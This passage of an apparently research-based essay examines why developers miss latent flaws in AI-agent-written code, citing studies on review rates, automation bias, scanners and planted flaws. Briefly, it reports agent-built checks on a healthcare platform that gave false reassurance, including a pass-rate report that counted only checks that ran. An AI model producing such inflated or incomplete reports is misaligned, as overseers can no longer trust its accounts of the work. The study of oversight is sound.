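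These figures measure how long issues persist, not how long they stay hidden. An issue can disappear because somebody rewrote the file for another reason, and a developer may have seen a remaining issue and ignored it. The overall survival rate is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues checked 99 issues by hand, and the accuracy figures they report imply that 48 had survived, about twice the overall rate. Their sample may have given more weight to small commits.

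Single cases are more informative about how flaws are discovered. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, the coding agent Devin wrote a line that used an undefined variable. The function would crash whenever it reached that line, an obvious symptom that path traversal lacks, yet the maintainer took 42 days to fix the bug.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, asked instead whether people change agents' code sooner than human code. They followed 648,959 lines from 215 open-source projects until the end of 2025. When every contribution was given equal weight, people had modified 28.0 percent of the lines attributed to agents and 34.5 percent of human lines. Bug fixes made up 35.6 percent of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5 percent of those that changed human code, a small difference that could be due to chance.

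Rahman and colleagues point out that code may stay unmodified because it works or because nobody has found its defects. They reasoned that if agents' defects were surfacing later, bug fixes would make up a noticeably larger share of the changes. That test misses any defect that nobody had found by the end of 2025. The download function, untouched for five months, would have counted as surviving well.

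*SWE-chat* (2026) provides the clearest sign that agents may leave more latent errors than people do. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues analysed nearly 18,000 sessions with coding agents that developers had chosen to share. When the agent wrote practically all of the code, a scanner found 0.47 new security warnings per 1,000 lines, about 3.8 times the rate of 0.12 for code that humans wrote themselves. These warnings may not all be real flaws, and developers may give agents different work from their own. For example, if agents write more of the code that handles files and outside requests, they will trigger more warnings even if they write it equally well.

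### Users who say nothing

In the *SWE-chat* sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts. They objected about as often when the agent wrote all of the code as when they wrote it themselves, although the agent's code had several times as many security warnings. Presumably they objected to problems they could see.

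Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, report that users were silent about failures much more often. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it identified failures in 62,557. In 79 percent of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

But a user who says nothing may still have noticed the error, closed the window and looked up the answer elsewhere. In 63 percent of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so left no reaction to the answer. Among conversations with more than one exchange, the share of failures without an overt reaction fell to 50 percent.

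Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old single-message requests. The newer models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. This is expected, because each conversation ends with the new model's answer, which the person who made the request never saw. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often today's users notice failures.

Even when somebody notices a flaw, it may not correct anyone's habits if that person doesn't report it. For example, a customer who receives another person's invoice may simply close it, leaving the developer who accepted the code unaware of the flaw.

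### Twice the output and no more reverts

A company that reviews less should eventually notice if lighter checking lets many more flaws through. In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per person had nearly doubled by the end. Meanwhile, the share of changes that at least one human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

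Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, declined slightly as a share of all changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Neither measure showed harm from the company's lighter review.

However, reverts are a poor measure of latent errors. A team usually reverts a change when it soon breaks something and undoing it is the quickest remedy. Five months later, customers depend on the download function, so the developer would add the missing check and leave the rest in place. The company would record this as a small fix rather than a revert.

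Two weeks is also a short time to wait for a bug fix. If flaws take six weeks to surface on average, and each hidden flaw has the same chance of surfacing every week, 28 percent will appear within the first two weeks. Growth in output also lowers the revert rate. Suppose a team reverts 2 percent of its changes, always six weeks later, while its output grows by 8 percent a month, roughly this company's rate. Reverts will then make up about 1.8 percent of each month's changes, because they undo changes from an earlier, smaller batch. He and colleagues recognise these limits. They take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and say that their measures miss defects and incidents.

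Quality may still have held up, because automated reviewers may have caught much of what people used to catch. The share of changes they examined rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The company's staff did not review AI-written code more lightly. AI-written changes were about as likely to receive a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9 percent more human comments. The number of changes had tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so a heavier workload explains the decline at least as well as misplaced trust does.

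Public projects show a similar pattern among the heaviest users of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from AI developers and from larger organisations with AI projects. Another person reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI throughout the period, but the share for "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents at once, fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Neither this analysis nor the company's data show whether developers who learned of a flaw reviewed more carefully afterwards.

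Light checking may also delay the discovery of flaws that could lead people to check more carefully. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Code in the Wild* that defects introduced by AI last longer where human review is shallow. This could be because neglected projects have both shallow reviews and slow repairs. But if a careful review would have found a flaw early, skipping that review leaves the flaw for a customer or an attacker to find.

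### The backlog of undiscovered flaws

A small calculation shows what the delay does. Suppose a developer accepts 20 tasks a week from an agent, 10 percent of them contain a latent error, and each error takes six weeks to come to light, as long as the one in Firecrawl took to fix. The number of undiscovered flaws at any time is then

20 × 0.10 × 6 = 12

The developer has accepted about 120 tasks by the time the first flaw surfaces. After that, two flaws surface every week, as many as the agent adds. A developer who hears about all of them can therefore work out the agent's real failure rate, with a delay of only six weeks. Flaws that nobody finds distort the estimate more than late ones, because the developer never counts them.

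| When the flaws surface | Flaws the developer hears about per week | Undiscovered flaws after a year |
|---|---|---|
| All after 6 weeks | 2 | 12 |
| All after 26 weeks | 2, but none in the first half-year | 52 |
| Half after 6 weeks, half never | 1 | 58 |
| A quarter after 6 weeks, the rest never | 0.5 | 81 |

In the last case, the developer hears about one flaw for every 40 tasks, so the agent appears 97.5 percent reliable when it is actually 90 percent reliable. The estimate would be just as wrong if colleagues found all the flaws but repaired most of them without telling the person who had accepted the work.

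The delay also makes it harder to learn whether better checking helps. Suppose the developer responds to the first report with longer reviews that catch half of all new flaws. For the next six weeks, reports will still arrive at two a week, because they concern work from before the change. The extra effort will seem useless, and the developer may abandon it just before the benefit appears. Cutting reviews short will seem harmless for the same reason, since the additional flaws won't surface for six weeks.

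By then, the agent may also have changed. During the period He and colleagues studied, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A flaw that took five months to surface could come from a model two releases old. The developer could reasonably doubt that the flaw is good evidence about the current model, but a developer who always reasons this way will dismiss every late discovery.

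Undiscovered flaws can also multiply, because agents copy insecure patterns from existing code. Sun and colleagues found that less secure existing code lowered the share of secure solutions by 35.4 percent on average in C and C++ projects, but by only 3.4 percent when agents built new web services. If each undiscovered flaw leads the agent to write another one every 20 weeks on average, the backlog levels off at 12 ÷ (1 − 6/20), or about 17 flaws instead of 12. If the agent copied each flaw at least once every six weeks on average, the backlog would never level off.

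### Following developers over time

To find out whether late discoveries change people's habits, researchers would have to follow developers for a year or so and record what they check in each change before accepting it. Ordinary review records are not enough, because an approval without a comment may follow an hour of reading or none. Specialists would also have to audit a random sample of the accepted changes, because researchers can't tell from the flaws that surface how many remain. A developer who accepts 20 tasks a week accepts about 1,000 in a year. If 10 percent are flawed, a thorough audit of 50 would find about five flawed ones.

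The audit would also make an experiment possible. The team would repair every serious flaw immediately and randomly choose when to tell the developer who had accepted it: that week, three months later or only when the study ended. Without this random choice, the comparison would be unreliable, because developers who check carelessly accept more flaws and so would be told about more of them.

The researchers would then compare how much each group checked before and after the news. They would need to count checks for the same kind of flaw separately, in case a developer who hears about path traversal only becomes more careful with file paths. If developers checked more closely for a week or two, then returned to their old habits, a discovery every few months would change little. If they stayed careful until the next discovery, the discoveries would correct the habit of light checking, but only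 after developers had accepted all the flaws in the backlog.

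## Which measures help people detect more errors

Trials of remedies also provide evidence about why people miss an agent's errors. If people check its work too little, anything that makes them check more should help. If they can't recognise the errors, extra checking will achieve little, and they need better evidence or more knowledge.

### Accountability, partners and prompts

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability in an experiment published in 2000. They had 181 people do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong, and told some of them they would have to answer for how they did. Those held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability gave them no new knowledge, so the other participants must have been able to avoid some of their errors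 with more effort.

Mosier and colleagues had already tried making professional pilots accountable, and it had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not the experimenters had made them so, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Perhaps the experimenters' demand added little to the responsibility pilots already have. It may also be that conscientious pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check more, in which case making others feel accountable might not change what they do.

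Holding developers accountable for results is difficult when errors are latent, because the person who accepted the work may never hear of them. A team can instead hold developers accountable for how they check a change, for example by asking them to explain, before they accept it, how they know it is safe. But a developer who has never heard of path traversal could give an honest and fairly detailed explanation that leaves it out.

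In another experiment by Skitka, neither a partner nor a prompt to verify significantly changed how many events people missed when the aid failed to announce them. On the flight task with gauges and a map, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The second member of each pair helped watch the displays while doing multiplication problems. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 percent.

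If two people each miss 31 percent of events independently, they will both miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time. The pairs missed far more than that. The multiplication problems probably took up much of the second person's attention, and each person may have left some of the watching to the other. Skitka cites earlier research in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when trying to spot brief flashes on a screen.

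The same experiment compared three kinds of training. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, a second learned that they must verify them, and a third was told to verify everything and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Out of six wrong instructions, the groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 respectively. Skitka reports that the group taught about the errors did better than both other groups. Based on a rough calculation from the averages and spreads, its advantage over the "could verify" group is fairly certain, but its advantage over the "must verify" group could easily be due to chance.

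None of the training reduced omission errors. When the aid gives a wrong instruction, people know when to check and which gauge to check it against, but they have neither cue when the aid fails to announce an event. Someone reviewing an agent's change knows when to check, but not where to look for a missing line of code.

In a follow-up study published in 2001, Mosier, Skitka and others tested 48 professional pilots. Automation bias persisted in two-person crews, and neither prompts to verify nor explicit training about the errors had any effect. The gain from training students may therefore not extend to professionals. More practice did not help either in trials that gave people up to 60 minutes of it, which agrees with the conclusion of Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

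### Taking the task back

Temporarily returning the automated task to people was a more successful remedy. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with the familiar combination of joystick, fuel pumps and automated engine gauges over three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group had to monitor the engines by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly had to do so. A control group kept the automation throughout.

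All the groups detected few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Two groups then did the task manually for ten minutes, and both detected significantly more failures than before once the automation resumed.

This result favours the attention account. A shifted pointer is easy to recognise without ten minutes of practice, so the manual work presumably restored the habit of looking for one. It may have reminded people how often the engines malfunctioned, and so how much there was to miss, but it can't have shown them how often the automation failed, because the automation was off at the time.

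A developer could do something similar by writing every tenth function without the agent. This might also maintain the knowledge needed to recognise flaws, which matters more when checking code than when monitoring gauges. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people finish a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. Most of their advantage disappeared when they had to extend the code without the agent.

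But taking back a programming task takes far more effort than watching gauges for ten minutes, and we can only guess whether it helps people detect latent errors. Someone who doesn't know about path traversal can write the download function by hand, make the same mistake as the agent and learn nothing from it. In the gauge task, manual control gave people plenty of visible malfunctions to find. Writing code by hand also gives them visible errors, such as crashes and failed tests, but it may not make them better at finding hidden ones.

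### Knowing which outputs to doubt

Telling people that an aid is right 90 percent of the time doesn't help them decide whether it is correct in a particular case. In a 2006 study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, 30 instructor pilots flew a series of simulated approaches with an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence level. Pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy better.

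Pilots who were shown confidence readings were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't produce the result they wanted. The aircraft's behaviour showed them within seconds whether the response was working, so they could act on a low confidence reading immediately. A developer who accepts a flawed change sees the application work normally, and so has no reason to reverse it.

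A confidence display could still help a developer decide which changes to review, provided that the agent is less confident about the ones with latent errors. Suppose an agent delivers 100 changes, 10 of which contain a latent error, and marks 20 as uncertain. The developer has time to review only 20 changes and finds 40 percent of the errors in them. If 6 of the 10 errors are in marked changes, reviewing those changes will catch 2.4 errors on average, compared with 0.8 for 20 changes picked at random. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to latent errors, the marked changes will contain about 2 errors, and reviewing them will work no better than picking at random. It could work even worse if the agent is most confident about changes that contain latent errors, which may happen with a routine download function that passes all its tests.

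Some tools choose when to consult the developer. Shukla and colleagues cite a study in which 81 percent of 48 users preferred checkpoints during the work to a single confirmation at the end. This preference doesn't show that checkpoints help users detect more errors, since people can prefer a checkpoint even if they find no errors there.

The test of Hedwig, an agent that learns when to ask for approval, compared its requests with a language model's judgments and didn't measure whether people detected errors. The researchers gave Hedwig an invented history of decisions by a cautious developer, then had it make 11 changes to files. The language model judged that 4 of the changes needed approval. Hedwig asked about all 4 and 2 others, while Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, asked about only 2 of the 4. When given the history of a more permissive developer, Hedwig still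 asked 4 times, although the language model judged that no approval was needed.

The judge was deciding which changes deserved a look, not which contained errors. Two of the 4 were new functions open to outside callers, and the download function would presumably count as one of those, so Hedwig might have stopped to ask about it. The developer would then have looked at the same line of code as before, with the same chance of seeing the error.

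### Warnings and reminders about AI-written code

A general warning to be careful doesn't tell people what to check. In the experiment with a manipulated ChatGPT by Naiakshina and colleagues, security prompts, warnings about insecure suggestions and official guidelines on storing passwords made developers more aware of security. Nearly a third of those warned still accepted the weak code. That share alone doesn't measure how much the warning helped, because that requires a comparison with developers who saw the same code without a warning.

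The study of password storage by Yardim and colleagues offers better evidence of a gain, because the researchers scored the code before and after a reminder. They asked 41 freelance developers who had stored readable passwords to make the storage secure. In the paper's scoring, 24 then submitted a version that earned at least 5 points out of 7, 11 submitted one that scored below 5, and 6 changed nothing.

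So a single request was enough for well over half of these developers, but not for the other 17. Once somebody asks for security, an assistant may supply knowledge that the developer lacks. In the group originally told to use AI, 8 of the 12 developers who had used it reached 5 points after the reminder, while none of the 5 who had not used it reached that score. But the developers had chosen whether to follow the instruction, so those who used AI may have differed from the rest in other ways.

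Reminders helped with code but not in cockpits, possibly because the reminders themselves were different. "Verify" appeared with every cockpit instruction, right or wrong, and participants could soon have learned to ignore it. Yardim and colleagues made their request once, named the missing property and asked only people whose code lacked it. They could do this because they had already inspected the code. A manager who knew that much about a developer's download function would report the bug instead of sending a reminder.

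A checklist is the nearest practical substitute for expertise. Someone who knows about path traversal can write "try to request a file outside the allowed folder" once, and developers who have never heard of the flaw can follow that instruction on every change that handles files. This helps with latent errors because the test reveals the flaw before an attacker finds it. It doesn't help with flaws that nobody thought to include.

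### Scanners and reviewing agents

Software can carry out such checks, which people may find boring. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write Python programs for 26 tasks prone to known security weaknesses, including path traversal. A separate language model reviewed each program. The model that wrote the program then repaired it using the review, examples of similar vulnerabilities, and advice on fixing them. In another version, it also received warnings from two conventional scanners.

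The scanners reported an average of 1.34 warnings per program before the repairs. The average fell by 42 percent after repairs based on the model's review, and by 57 percent after repairs that also used the scanners' warnings. But 20 percent of the repairs in the first group and 18 percent in the second introduced at least one new kind of warning.

Scanners measured these gains, so the results don't show whether people detect more errors. Nobody tried to attack the programs, either. The 57 percent figure may also be somewhat inflated, because the model had seen the warnings from the same scanners that later measured the improvement. A repair that silenced a warning without removing the weakness would have counted as a success. The 42 percent figure is better evidence because the reviewing model worked separately from the scanners.

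Models can also find many flaws that developers have missed in practice. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* analysed 2,315 pieces of GPT-written C, C++ and C# code from developers' real conversations. Scanners and manual inspection found 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files. Given those files, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, all since overtaken by newer models, found 46, 44 and 45 of the vulnerabilities. That is about 80 percent, well above the programmers' detection rate for silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, although the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

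Every file in that test contained a vulnerability, so the test can't show how often the models would raise false alarms about sound code. The 56 vulnerabilities include only those the researchers found with their own scanners and inspection, so a flaw that neither method caught would not have counted as missed.

Scanners and reviewing agents address the recognition problem directly, because they bring knowledge that the developer lacks. They also bring back the attention problem, since the developer now has another automated system to trust. Suppose a developer working alone finds 40 percent of latent errors. A scanner finds a share *s* of them, and the developer reviews the code after a clean scan and finds a share *d′* of the rest. Together they find

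*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d′*

| Share the scanner finds | Total found if the developer still finds 40% of the rest | Total found if the developer finds only 10% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52% | 28% |
| 50% | 70% | 55% |
| 80% | 88% | 82% |

If a clean scan reassures the developer this much, a scanner has to find more than a third of the errors before it raises the overall detection rate. A good scanner finds well over a third, but *s* varies greatly between kinds of flaw. A scanner may find most path traversal flaws and almost none of the cases where two customers receive each other's invoices. For the invoice flaw, the reassured developer's detection rate falls from 40 to about 10 percent, however well the scanner does on average. Detection by people reading mammograms may have fallen similarly for cancers that their software left unmarked. None of these tests of scanners and reviewing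 models had people review the code afterwards, so *d′* is unknown.

Automated checks can also fail silently, as they did in Wu's personal assistant. Ferris and Bonilla followed a healthcare platform that its operator, who had no formal training in software engineering, built with coding agents. One agent wrote the code, and others reviewed it with no access to the conversation in which it was written. In six months of records, the researchers found several checks that gave false reassurance. Backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure.

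Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 10 of 100 scheduled checks never start and 88 of the others pass, such a report shows a pass rate of 98 percent instead of 88 percent. The worst incident, by contrast, involved a false alarm. A monitor wrongly classified long-running work as a failure and disrupted the platform by repeatedly trying to repair it.

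The operator's agents had accumulated checks for 69 of 84 concerns listed in published security and health-privacy standards. This count shows only that the checks existed, not that they worked, and Ferris and Bonilla do not conclude that the platform was secure. The reviewing agents belonged to the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same errors. For some difficult decisions the operator consulted models from several companies, which should reduce that risk, though the study didn't measure by how much.

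### Planting known flaws

Because tests can be unreliable, the operator recreated a failure on purpose to see whether the test caught it. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. Software engineers call a systematic version of this mutation testing. For example, if the agent had written a proper path check for the download function, the developer could delete it and run the tests again. If they still passed, none of them was testing the path check.

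Teams could test human reviewers the same way, by planting flaws in some of the changes they review. Airport security software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and immediately shows the screener whether they caught the fake. Two findings suggest this would help somewhat. People who had seen an aid fail in training checked it more, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results.

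In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe's group studied simulated baggage searches with long periods when targets were rare and people got no feedback, conditions still closer to the problem of latent errors. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people find more targets during those periods. The practice mainly made people readier to report a target. That should help reviewers who half notice a flaw and let it pass, though it should also lead to more false alarms, and it won't help reviewers who see nothing suspicious.

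Planting flaws also gives a team a number that ordinary review can't provide, the share of flaws that its reviewers find. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed estimating the total by adding known errors to a program:

estimated real flaws = real flaws found × (flaws planted ÷ planted flaws found)

If reviewers find 3 of 10 planted flaws and also 3 real ones, the estimate is 10 real flaws, 7 of them still in the code. This estimate is very rough, because finding 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 7 to 65 percent, which puts the number of real flaws between 5 and 45. A team would need to plant many more flaws to get a useful figure.

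Planting flaws works only if someone knows the right answers and reveals them promptly. The team has to record each planted flaw and remove it before the change goes live, or the exercise will create the kind of vulnerability it was meant to prevent. Reviewers should learn the result within minutes or hours, because feedback that arrives weeks later would be no more useful than discovering a real flaw that late.

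The estimate also assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. They are probably easier, because people plant the kinds of flaw they already know about. With practice, reviewers will find more of the planted kinds, so the measured detection rate will rise even if reviewers get no better at finding other kinds. Teams can widen the range by planting copies of flaws from their own code that were found late, but that still leaves out kinds nobody has found.
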